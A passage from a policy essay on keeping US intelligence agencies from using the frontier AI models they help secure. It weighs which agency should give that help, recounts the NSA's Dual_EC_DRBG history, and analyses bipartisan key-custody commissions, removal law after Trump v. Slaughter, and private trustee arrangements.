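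This litigation is some evidence that courts can enforce a line between soldiers and police. But the appeals court's final ruling on Los Angeles came 16 months after the troops arrived and about ten months after they left, and an agency with a frontier model could do a great deal during a delay that long.

### How far the comparison holds

A rule that bars certain kinds of acts, whatever their purpose, would work well for AI. A soldier can know that soldiers don't make arrests without knowing why a commander wants someone arrested. Similarly, an agency engineer could learn never to send requests to a model, and wouldn't have to decide whether a particular request served a security purpose.

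AI security work could also adopt a shared professional norm like the military's, but the norm would take time to build. On the day of the Los Angeles order, an Army official said at a briefing that Guard members would lose the ability to do police work once they came under federal command, and everyone present agreed. Every soldier and Marine on the mission was then trained on the rules. Intelligence officers have no similar tradition of refraining from using a model they are guarding.

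Los Angeles also showed how such a norm fails under pressure. When the general in charge objected to the first plan for a show of force in a city park, a senior Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty. The defense secretary approved a revised operation, which went ahead three weeks later. The troops had instructions to report rule violations, but none are known to have done so.

The military's self-restraint may also be easier to maintain than the restraint a firewall would require. Police work takes soldiers away from preparing for war, and many officers are glad to avoid it. An intelligence agency, however, has strong reasons to want a frontier model, so a norm that works when people have little desire to break it could fail there.

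The most important difference is that the public can see soldiers in the street but can't see an agency using a model. When soldiers blocked a road near a farm in Carpinteria, California, the town's vice mayor filmed them turning away a woman with a megaphone, and the video became evidence at the trial. Even so, the general who commanded the troops couldn't tell from some photographs whether the people in them were his soldiers or immigration agents. Inside a data center, a request from an agency and a request from a company employee might differ only in the name on the account.

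### What an AI version would need to add

An AI law could keep the basic form of the 1878 Act and its companion statutes, with a list of permitted help and a ban on direct use. But Congress never defined what it means to "execute the laws," and judges took almost a century to develop the main tests. The scope rule and the model clause avoid that problem by naming the barred acts. They also cover intelligence work and require a record of every access, which matters more when no bystander can see a model running. The history of the 1878 Act suggests making a few more points explicit:

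- **Every agency and contractor.** The 1878 Act covers only the military, so a copy of it would leave the FBI free to run a model it was guarding.

- **Acts, whatever officials call them.** If an engineer runs the model, it shouldn't matter that the request form describes the work as protection.
- **Written exceptions.** Someone outside the agency should get a copy of any exception before the work begins, so that a spoken instruction can't cancel part of the training.
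- **A second party that can sue.** An independent body needs the same right to go to court as the developer, in case the developer has agreed to the misuse or is afraid to complain.
- **A cost to the agency.** In *Dreyer*, the government broke the rules and kept its evidence. The model clause penalizes officials, but an agency that ran a model unlawfully should also have to delete the results, including any reports it based on them.

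## Choosing which agency gives the help

An agency will find it easier to obey a ban on running a model if it has little desire to run one. The NSA knows more than any other American agency about how foreign services steal secrets, but it also has some of the strongest reasons to want the models for itself. The government can accept that conflict of interest to get the NSA's expertise, or it can give the work to an agency that wants the models less but would probably not protect them as well.

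### The candidates

| Agency | What it does well | Interest in using the models | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Knows how foreign services attack and can imitate them | Strong, for spying and hacking | Decides which models count as covered |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Helps companies prevent and respond to intrusions | Mostly defensive | Few |
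| CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center | Measures what unreleased models can do | Weak | Its department controls exports |
| Energy Department laboratories | Guard sites and run classified computers | Strong, for research and weapons work | Could end up hosting a model |
| FBI | Catches spies and investigates thefts | Moderate | May investigate the companies it helps |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Gives public advice backed by secret intelligence | Weak itself, strong in its parent agency | Belongs to GCHQ, which intercepts communications |

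CAISI looks like the best neutral helper. It is part of the standards agency NIST, which has no intelligence or military operations that would use the models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI's agreements cover five developers and allow testing in classified environments.

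But CAISI is small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has changed its name to CAISSI (the new letters stand for "Super Intelligence") and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its parent, the Commerce Department, also has a conflict, because it can restrict the sale of the unreleased models that companies show CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the June directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI.

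CISA has a suitable mission but lacks some of the skill. It doesn't break into foreign services' computers, so it depends on the NSA and others for some of its best warnings. It also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

The FBI is the obvious agency to investigate a spy on a developer's staff, but a company that invites FBI agents in may expose itself to a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force on AI with the FBI as a member. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will organize the department's criminal and civil AI enforcement, including against companies that break the law.

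### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. It also protects the government's classified networks and advises on the encryption that everyone else uses. Both jobs need the same experts but sometimes call for opposite decisions. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became a national standard. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against attacks cleverer than trying every key, but also pressed the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which meant that anyone with enough computers to try every key could do so 256 times faster than with 64.

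A later standard did more damage to the agency's reputation. Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator of the random numbers from which software makes encryption keys, and NIST published it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a type of curve where multiplying a point by a whole number is easy but undoing the multiplication is practically impossible. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number s. It computes the point sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
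2. It then computes sP, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes its next secret number.
3. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can work out sQ from the output and multiply it by d, which gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
4. The result reveals the next secret number, and therefore everything the generator will produce from then on.

The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 candidates, which takes a computer very little time.

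Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 but didn't claim that anyone knew d. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Times identified this generator as one of those standards. The NSA has never confirmed that it planted a weakness, but in 2015 its research director called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after the 2007 warning.

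Others can also exploit a hidden weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered unauthorized code in its network equipment, which used a version of the same generator. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with one of their own, which would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard. In 2013 it told people to stop using the generator, and over the next two years it removed the generator from its guidance. Outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published principles for developing its encryption standards more openly, although the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

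This history matters for CAISI, which belongs to the same institute, because a neutral agency offers little protection if it has to take the NSA's word on the hardest technical questions.

### The advice to separate them

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five experts to review US surveillance. In December 2013 their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The experts worried that attacking systems could conflict with defending them, and that defensive work would get less attention. A successful break-in produces intelligence that senior managers can see, but when defense works, there is usually little for them to notice.

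The experts knew the main objection to a split, which is that people learn to defend systems by attacking them. They thought specialists from the two agencies could and should keep working together afterward.

Obama left the defensive directorate inside the NSA. In 2016 the NSA did the opposite of what the experts had advised and merged its defensive and intelligence directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Admiral Michael Rogers, its director, thought the walls between them kept each side from learning from the other. The agency partly reversed the merger in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate. In 2023 it announced the AI Security Center as part of its defensive work. The defensive staff have their own organization again, but they and the code breakers still work for the same director.

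The NSA's handling of software flaws shows that it may either exploit them or help get them fixed. According to press accounts, it used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. Hackers then used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2020, the NSA found another serious Windows flaw and reported it to Microsoft.

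The encryption discoveries that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 presented a similar choice. The NSA warned the public about them, though it said in a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director that there was no immediate and widespread threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that intelligence agencies, including American ones, collect encrypted data that they hope to read later. Outsiders can't know whether the NSA's code breakers are also using the discoveries.

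### Two jobs in one memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June directive on AI in national security, makes largely the same officials responsible for buying AI models and for helping companies secure them. Section 4(a) directs the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms to buy the most advanced models faster. Section 4(c) directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form security partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center. The partnerships can cover the usual help, from briefings to data center security, and research that companies can't do alone.

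Nothing in the memorandum's public text keeps the people who do one job away from the other. It asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable," which is a rule against duplication. Some of its other provisions would make a separation harder to maintain:

- Agencies must set up shared exchanges for AI models and data, so a model that one agency obtains may reach several others.
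- Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable or change a model that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that suspected misuse of such a model couldn't simply switch it off.
- Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the possible reasons. A company in a dispute over military use might therefore need a waiver to keep receiving some warnings about spies.

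In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, counts security partnerships and lucrative contracts among the incentives the government offers firms whose models it needs. He broadly supports the approach and wants Congress to write its safeguards into law. He also notes that President Biden's framework sent the testing of frontier models through NIST, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions.

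The deadline for both the purchasing changes and the partnerships was October 3, 2026. The government doesn't appear to have published the results of either. A classified annex was due a month earlier and may contain limits that the public can't see.

### "Access to all the models"

Executive Order 14409 had already put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need early review. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute says a company can decline to join the program but can't refuse to have its model labeled as needing review, because the NSA uses a classified benchmark that the company can't see or contest. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an intelligence agency will also help decide which outside organizations get the most capable models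 early.

On August 27 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models." According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA was talking to developers to carry out the voluntary testing program, and its strategy also aimed to acquire AI faster. Access might mean using a service hosted by the developer, running a model in a government-controlled environment, or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. He said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

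That reassurance is about lawful use, but a firewall would also rule out some lawful uses. The bigger problem is that the NSA approaches a developer as both tester and customer. A company that wants help against Chinese spies will find it awkward to accept the agency's testers but refuse to sell to it.

In October President Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Clayton said the force would have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government, so its report should be due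 in early 2027.

The task force met on November 12 and discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also considered how to get critical industries to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Public accounts of its work so far mention no plan to separate security help from use of the models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Others argued that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money.

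### Weighing a split

The best argument for keeping both jobs at the NSA is competence. An agency that spies on foreign hackers may learn which developer they plan to attack next, and its own hackers know which methods of attack work. A separate defensive agency would receive some of this secondhand, after the NSA had removed details that might expose a source.

The argument from speed is weaker than it first appears. An hour's delay in a warning could matter a great deal during an intrusion, but the NSA can send warnings straight to the developer under either arrangement because they don't require access to the model. Delay would mainly affect deeper help, such as removing an intruder from a server, and the developer can choose in advance who will provide it.

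A split would duplicate some work, and the two agencies would compete to hire the few people who can imitate the best state hackers. Money is less of a problem, since even ten times CAISI's budget would be small compared with what developers spend on a frontier model.

Trust is the best reason to have one agency help secure AI models and another use them. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two encryption methods that the NSA had designed, after experts from several allied countries questioned the agency's motives, although nobody had found a hidden weakness in the methods. An AI developer with similar doubts might accept the NSA's security briefings but not disclose its own break-ins, which would leave it less well protected than if it spoke openly with a less capable agency.

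These considerations favor dividing the work by how close it gets to the model. The NSA would send warnings and classified advice from outside. CISA or a much larger CAISI would do any work inside a developer's systems. For the hardest test attacks, the civilian agency could borrow NSA specialists, who would take its orders and stay out of the NSA's hacking operations for a couple of years afterward. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

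The plan depends on Congress paying for a civilian team that doesn't yet exist. Until that team exists, a strict split between security help and government use of the models could leave developers relying on an agency that can't stop the attackers they worry about most.

### A wall inside one agency

Britain tried a compromise in 2016, the year that the NSA merged its two sides, by creating the NCSC within GCHQ. The NCSC has its own chief executive, a public identity and offices in London, and companies can call it about an intrusion. GCHQ's published process for software flaws presumes that telling the maker is usually best, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that considers the most difficult cases. This gives the defenders real influence, although they still work for an intelligence agency. Germany and France go further by keeping their main cyber defense agencies outside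 their intelligence services.

A civilian body that is separate from the intelligence services can still give them access to a model. The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that Britain's intelligence services got access to Anthropic's Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which is not part of GCHQ. So the rule has to cover what the agency giving the help passes to other agencies, as well as what it does itself.

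An American version could keep the AI Security Center at the NSA but separate it more strictly from the agency's intelligence work. Its staff would use separate computers and would have to wait before moving to the intelligence side. Congress would give the center its own budget, which the NSA director couldn't spend on spying. The center's head would report to a civilian official elsewhere in the Defense Department. Purchases would go through a different office, so nobody would discuss a sale and a security problem in the same meeting.

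Several signs would suggest that such a wall was failing:

- Testers move directly from a developer's network to a hacking unit.
- The agency asks for more access than a test needs, or wants to keep it when the test ends.
- Intelligence staff see the flaws before the developer does.
- The director borrows defensive staff for urgent operations and doesn't return them.
- The center's leadership post stays empty for months.
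- Developers stop reporting intrusions, or hire private firms for work that the agency offers free.

A developer would notice a request for too much access, but couldn't see most of the others without the agency's personnel files and internal messages. A determined director could also remove the firewall in one reorganization, much as the NSA did in 2016. That is a good reason for someone outside the agency to hold the keys to the weights, whichever agency helps.

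## Sharing custody among commissioners from both parties

If one official outside the helping agency held the keys to a model's weights, a president could quickly replace that official, and a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one person. A commission with members from both parties would divide the keys among them. Several commissioners would then have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights for the government, and they wouldn't all owe their jobs to the same politicians. But this design has had a much weaker legal basis since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss most commissioners at will.

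Davidson and colleagues want a similar rule for military AI, under which no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but expect technically enforced limits to last longer because nobody can remove them alone. Hastings-Woodhouse would fill the board of a government-run project with technical experts. They would understand what they were approving, but a president who chose all of them could choose loyal ones. A custody commission could instead hire experts as staff and give the keys to members from both parties.

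### What the commissioners would control

A government commission that held every key could shut a company down by refusing to unlock its models. The developer should therefore keep the keys it needs for ordinary work, and the commission should control a second lock on a few exceptional acts:

- copying the weights to machines that the developer doesn't run
- opening the sealed hardware to agency staff, for example during an intrusion
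- adding software to the approved list at an agency's request

Each of these would need the developer's key as well as enough of the commissioners' keys. The commissioners' keys are needed because a developer afraid of export controls might give in to pressure and reluctantly hand over a copy of the weights. Requiring the developer's key as well protects against commissioners who side with an agency. The arrangement works only if the developer has sealed the weights so that even its own executives can't read them.

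### The terms of a charter

Congress would create the commission by passing a charter. The charter's list of forbidden acts should bind the commissioners as well as the agencies, so that commissioners couldn't run the model, choose its tasks, delay a release, or trade their votes for favors from the company. They also shouldn't work for an AI developer or an intelligence agency for some years before and after their terms.

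Five members would be a reasonable number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats, and so does the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programs. A larger commission is harder to corrupt if the share of members who must agree stays the same, but it leaks more easily and gives foreign intelligence services more people to approach.

Charters usually achieve party balance by capping one party at a bare majority, which here means three seats. The cap doesn't guarantee that the other party is represented, because a president can leave the remaining seats empty or fill them with people who agree with him. Congress can't choose the members itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in which congressional leaders appointed four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. A charter can let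 the other party's leaders recommend names, but the president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them.

Staggered terms limit how many seats one president fills if the terms are long enough. With five seats and six-year terms, like the PCLOB's, a president fills three or four seats in four years. Ten-year terms would normally cut this to two. Members should also stay until their successors arrive, so that slow Senate confirmations don't empty the commission.

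The commission's quorum, the number of members who must take part before it can act, should equal the number of keys needed to open the lock. A lawyer can argue that a legal rule like the quorum doesn't apply in a particular case, but if the lock needs four keys, three members still can't open it.

Congress could give the commission a standing source of money, so that neither a president's budget nor a shutdown could cut off its funding. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024.

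It is harder to decide who may sue when an agency breaks the charter. The commission is an obvious candidate, but the majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) placed the discretionary power to seek judicial relief at "the very core of executive authority," so a commission with that power would have a weaker claim to independence from the president. Congress could instead give the right to sue to the developer, to states, and to people or firms harmed by the misuse. Members of Congress mostly can't sue over injuries to Congress as a whole.

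### How many keyholders should have to agree

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that each of five commissioners has a 20% chance of giving in to a bribe, a threat or misplaced loyalty, and that the chances are independent. The chance that exactly j of them give in is

P(j) = C(5, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. If three keys open the lock, an attacker needs three, four or five corrupt members. The chances of these are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, which add up to about 5.8%.

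Raising the threshold makes corruption less dangerous but deadlock more likely. Suppose also that each member is independently unavailable 10% of the time because of illness, travel or a vacancy.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that enough members are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41.0% |

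Requiring four keys seems best for these exceptional acts. A day's delay in copying weights to a government site would rarely hurt anyone, but nobody can take back a copy once an agency has misused it. An 8.1% chance of deadlock would be harder to accept during an intrusion, so the developer should be able to disconnect the machines without the commission's keys.

These figures assume that members act independently, but members of the same party may not. Suppose the three members from one party always act together and have a 20% chance of giving in as a group. At a threshold of three, the risk rises from 5.8% to 20%. At four, the group also needs one of the other two members, so the risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²), or 7.2%. The threshold should therefore be higher than the number of seats one party can hold.

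The five members are not independent if one person can replace them all. If there is a 20% chance that a president would do so in order to misuse the model, the total risk at a threshold of four is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0067, or 20.5%, compared with 0.67% if the members could not be replaced. At a threshold of three, the total risk is 24.6%. No threshold can bring it below 20%.

### A commission or several agencies

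Congress could avoid creating a new body by dividing the keys among existing departments, such as Energy, Commerce, Treasury, Justice and Defense. These departments already have cleared staff and guarded buildings, and they could probably act faster than a commission. Their rivalries would also be a small safeguard, since Commerce has no obvious reason to help the NSA get a model.

But the president can dismiss the head of every department. A federal law on vacancies also usually lets him install an acting head without a new Senate vote, so he could gain control of all five keys quickly. Several of these departments also want the models for their own work. The vacancies law doesn't cover the members of most independent commissions, so a president who fired commissioners would normally have to leave their seats empty until the Senate confirmed replacements, unless a long Senate recess let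 him fill them temporarily.

A commission is therefore the safer custodian even when its members have no protection from dismissal. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that originally had custody of American nuclear weapons, is a precedent.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

Removal protection is the traditional defense against wholesale replacement. The Supreme Court approved it for commissions in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner over policy disagreements. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt because they saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, rather than executive. Congress used the same formula for dozens of later commissions.

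The Court began narrowing the precedent long before abandoning it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that Congress couldn't protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from at-will removal. It still allowed that protection for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power, which might have included a custody commission.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the ruling to the single director of the agency that regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The justices held that the president's removal power doesn't depend on how much power an agency has, so a small commission couldn't use its size to justify protecting its members from removal. They also presumed that the president can remove an agency head at will unless the law says otherwise.

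The case that ended the formula began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He cited none of the reasons for removal listed in the law, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

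Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can hold responsible only if he can dismiss the people who exercise it for him. He considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies all executive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent called the decision "grievously wrong." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she found a much wider range of views among the founders than the majority admitted, and predicted "chaos" over the questions it left open. The ruling also effectively ends the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

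Roberts's argument about accountability also applies to AI. If five commissioners refused to unlock a model that could have stopped an attack, voters would have no way to punish them. But the argument depends on voters being able to find out what the president's subordinates did, and voters may never learn that an agency secretly used a model.

### The exceptions that remain

The majority said its decision did not cover every protected official. It acknowledged that some offices have no executive power, such as those whose work is "of an investigative and informative nature." It also left open the status of judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court.

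The Court treated the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, separately. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it let Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's governors, keep her seat while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which goes back to the national banks of the early republic.

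A custody commission would fit these exceptions badly. The Congressional Research Service quotes the majority's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." Commissioners who refused to give the NSA a key could argue that the NSA isn't a private party. The administration would reply that deciding when the government may use a model for national defense is plainly an executive function, and it would probably win. A commission that only inspected records and reported to Congress, without holding any keys, would have a better claim to an exception.

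Historical precedent helps an AI commission less than it helps a bank regulator, because no founding-era institution held anything like model weights. Even for bank regulators, it is unclear how far that precedent extends. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case brought by two fired members of the board that regulates credit unions. According to *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026), the judges examined how far the board's work overlaps with the Federal Reserve's.

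### How the privacy board lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had most of the features that a custody charter would include. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. According to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*, the Senate confirms its members to staggered terms, and they can't be employees of the executive branch.

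On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump took office, two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that the White House dismissed them when they didn't. The chair was already due to leave, so the board was left with one Republican and no quorum. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

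LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. The appeals court suspended his order on July 1. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*, the appeals judges thought that officials of this rank are protected only if a law explicitly restricts their dismissal, and the board's law doesn't. In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

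The court finally heard the case in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent to protect them from removal by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause that had let members serve at the president's pleasure, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. The Justice Department had argued in an earlier filing that the law contains no clear protection against removal, and that it was implausible that Congress had created one when it rewrote the law in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

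Because the board mainly reviews and advises, it may be one of the bodies without executive power that *Slaughter* did not affect. But if the judges find that the board's law never protected its members, they may not rule on that question.

A court victory would come too late for Felten, who could have stayed until January 29, 2026, at the latest under the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. A president who fires commissioners can therefore lose in court and still keep them out for the rest of their terms. Explicit protection against removal would at least have given LeBlanc and Felten a stronger case in 2025, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally good law.

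### Rules that still work when the president can fire members

The PCLOB's empty seats reduced scrutiny of the agencies it was supposed to watch. Empty seats on a custody commission would instead keep the exceptional lock shut. Suppose that opening the lock takes four keys, the president's party holds three seats, and the president fires the two members from the other party. The remaining three can't open it, and the president can get a fourth key only if the Senate confirms someone from outside his party.

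The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress can still use quorum and supermajority rules after *Slaughter*, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedures for how agencies act. It warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. The labor board, for example, lost its quorum in 2025. It did not regain one until late that year and was in danger of losing it again in August 2026, according to National Law Review's *Trump's Latest NLRB Pick Could Swing Biden-Era Precedent* (2026). The cap on party seats is legally weaker than the voting rule, since the administration could argue that it interferes with the president's choice of nominees. A president could also get around the cap by nominating a loyal independent, or a member of the other party who always agrees with him.

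The charter should also require that a dismissed member's key stop working at once and that a successor receive a new one only after the Senate confirms them. No court has decided whether such a rule would unlawfully penalize dismissal. The best available defense is probably that the rule restricts the commission's powers rather than the president's right to fire its members.

When the Supreme Court finds a restriction on removing an agency's members unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that restriction and leaves the agency's powers intact. For a custody commission this could be the worst result, because the president would control the members and they would still hold the keys. Congress could write a clause that cancels all the commission's keys if a court strikes down its members' protection from removal. It should do so at the start, because a president would probably veto a later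 attempt to take powers back, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter*.

Requiring public notice of a dismissal is less burdensome and would probably survive a court challenge if the notice came when the official was dismissed or soon after. The president would have to tell Congress whom he had fired and why, and the commission would publish the number of working keys. A compulsory waiting period before the dismissal is more vulnerable to challenge because it would keep an official in office against the president's wishes. Notice doesn't stop a determined president, as the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed, but it would warn the developer not to use its own key.

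### Keyholders the president can't fire

The Constitution makes Congress an awkward outside keyholder, though it is the most obvious one. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. In 1991 it struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could veto decisions by the authority that runs Washington's airports. A congressional veto over unlocking model weights would look much like that board's veto, but members of Congress could safely receive a record of every unlocking.

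Giving the keys to a body close to Congress might not help either. The US Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet the administration is trying to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports the administration's argument that Cook's victory doesn't entitle Perlmutter to stay while her case proceeds.

Federal judges are better placed, because they serve for life and the president can't fire them. The safest model is a search warrant, in which an agency explains to a judge why it needs access and gets an order covering only that act. Judges have long issued such orders in secret cases as well as ordinary ones. But they know little about AI security, and in a secret hearing they usually hear only the government's side.

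Making a judge a commissioner would be riskier. Two early federal boards included the chief justice, and the majority in *Slaughter* thought the president could have removed him from those boards, though not from the Court. Judges could also appoint the keyholders. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court allowed judges to appoint a prosecutor who was protected from removal, but its reasoning relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. *A President Unbound*, a critique of *Slaughter*, argues that the ruling effectively overruled more cases than the one it named. The Congressional Research Service treats removal protection for such lower-ranking officers as an open question.

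State officials, chosen by voters or governors in several states, could also hold keys. Congress couldn't force them to, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order state officers to run a federal program. The justices worried partly that Congress could otherwise bypass the president by giving his work to the states. Relying on willing states might avoid the ban on compulsion, but it wouldn't necessarily resolve the concern about bypassing the president. A state also couldn't use its key to regulate a federal agency against federal law, and Congress could later override the arrangement. Most state governments would struggle to protect a key from a leading foreign intelligence service.

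Private keyholders are the easiest to defend in law if the developer chooses them. The Constitution limits how far Congress can give private people power over others, but a company isn't using government power when it decides by contract who must approve a copy of its own weights. The president can't fire the keyholders the company chooses, but he can still threaten its contracts or ask Congress for a law overriding the agreement, so the keyholders should have as little as possible to gain or lose from the government.

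## Putting private trustees between the government and the developer

Private trustees already guard sensitive assets in the United States, but they do it on the government's behalf. When a foreign company buys an American defense contractor, the Defense Department can make the buyer hand its voting rights to US citizens whom the department approves. TikTok offered the government a more elaborate version. Both arrangements use a trusted custodian, a private body that stands between an owner and an asset and enforces agreed limits on the owner. An AI firewall needs a custodian that can also refuse the government, which neither arrangement was designed to provide.

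### Separating a defense contractor from its foreign owner

Officials call the problem foreign ownership, control or influence, or FOCI. A company under FOCI can't access classified information until it accepts measures to address the risk. The industrial security rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, list measures ranging from a written promise to almost complete separation from the foreign owner.

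| Arrangement | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director | Its shares, while the board certifies each year that the owner has no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a board seat but not control | The seat, alongside at least one outside director with a clearance |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A minority on the board and a direct voice in the business |
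| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Legal title to the shares, but not the votes |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | The financial benefit, while trustees hold title and vote |

Proxy agreements and voting trusts are nearly identical in practice. Three proxy holders or trustees join the company's board, according to the Defense Security Service's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*. They must live in the United States, hold security clearances and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. They run the company as if they owned it, choosing its officers and approving its plans. The agreement can still require the owner's consent for a few decisions that could wipe out its investment, such as selling a large part of the assets, borrowing against them, merging, dissolving the company or filing for bankruptcy.

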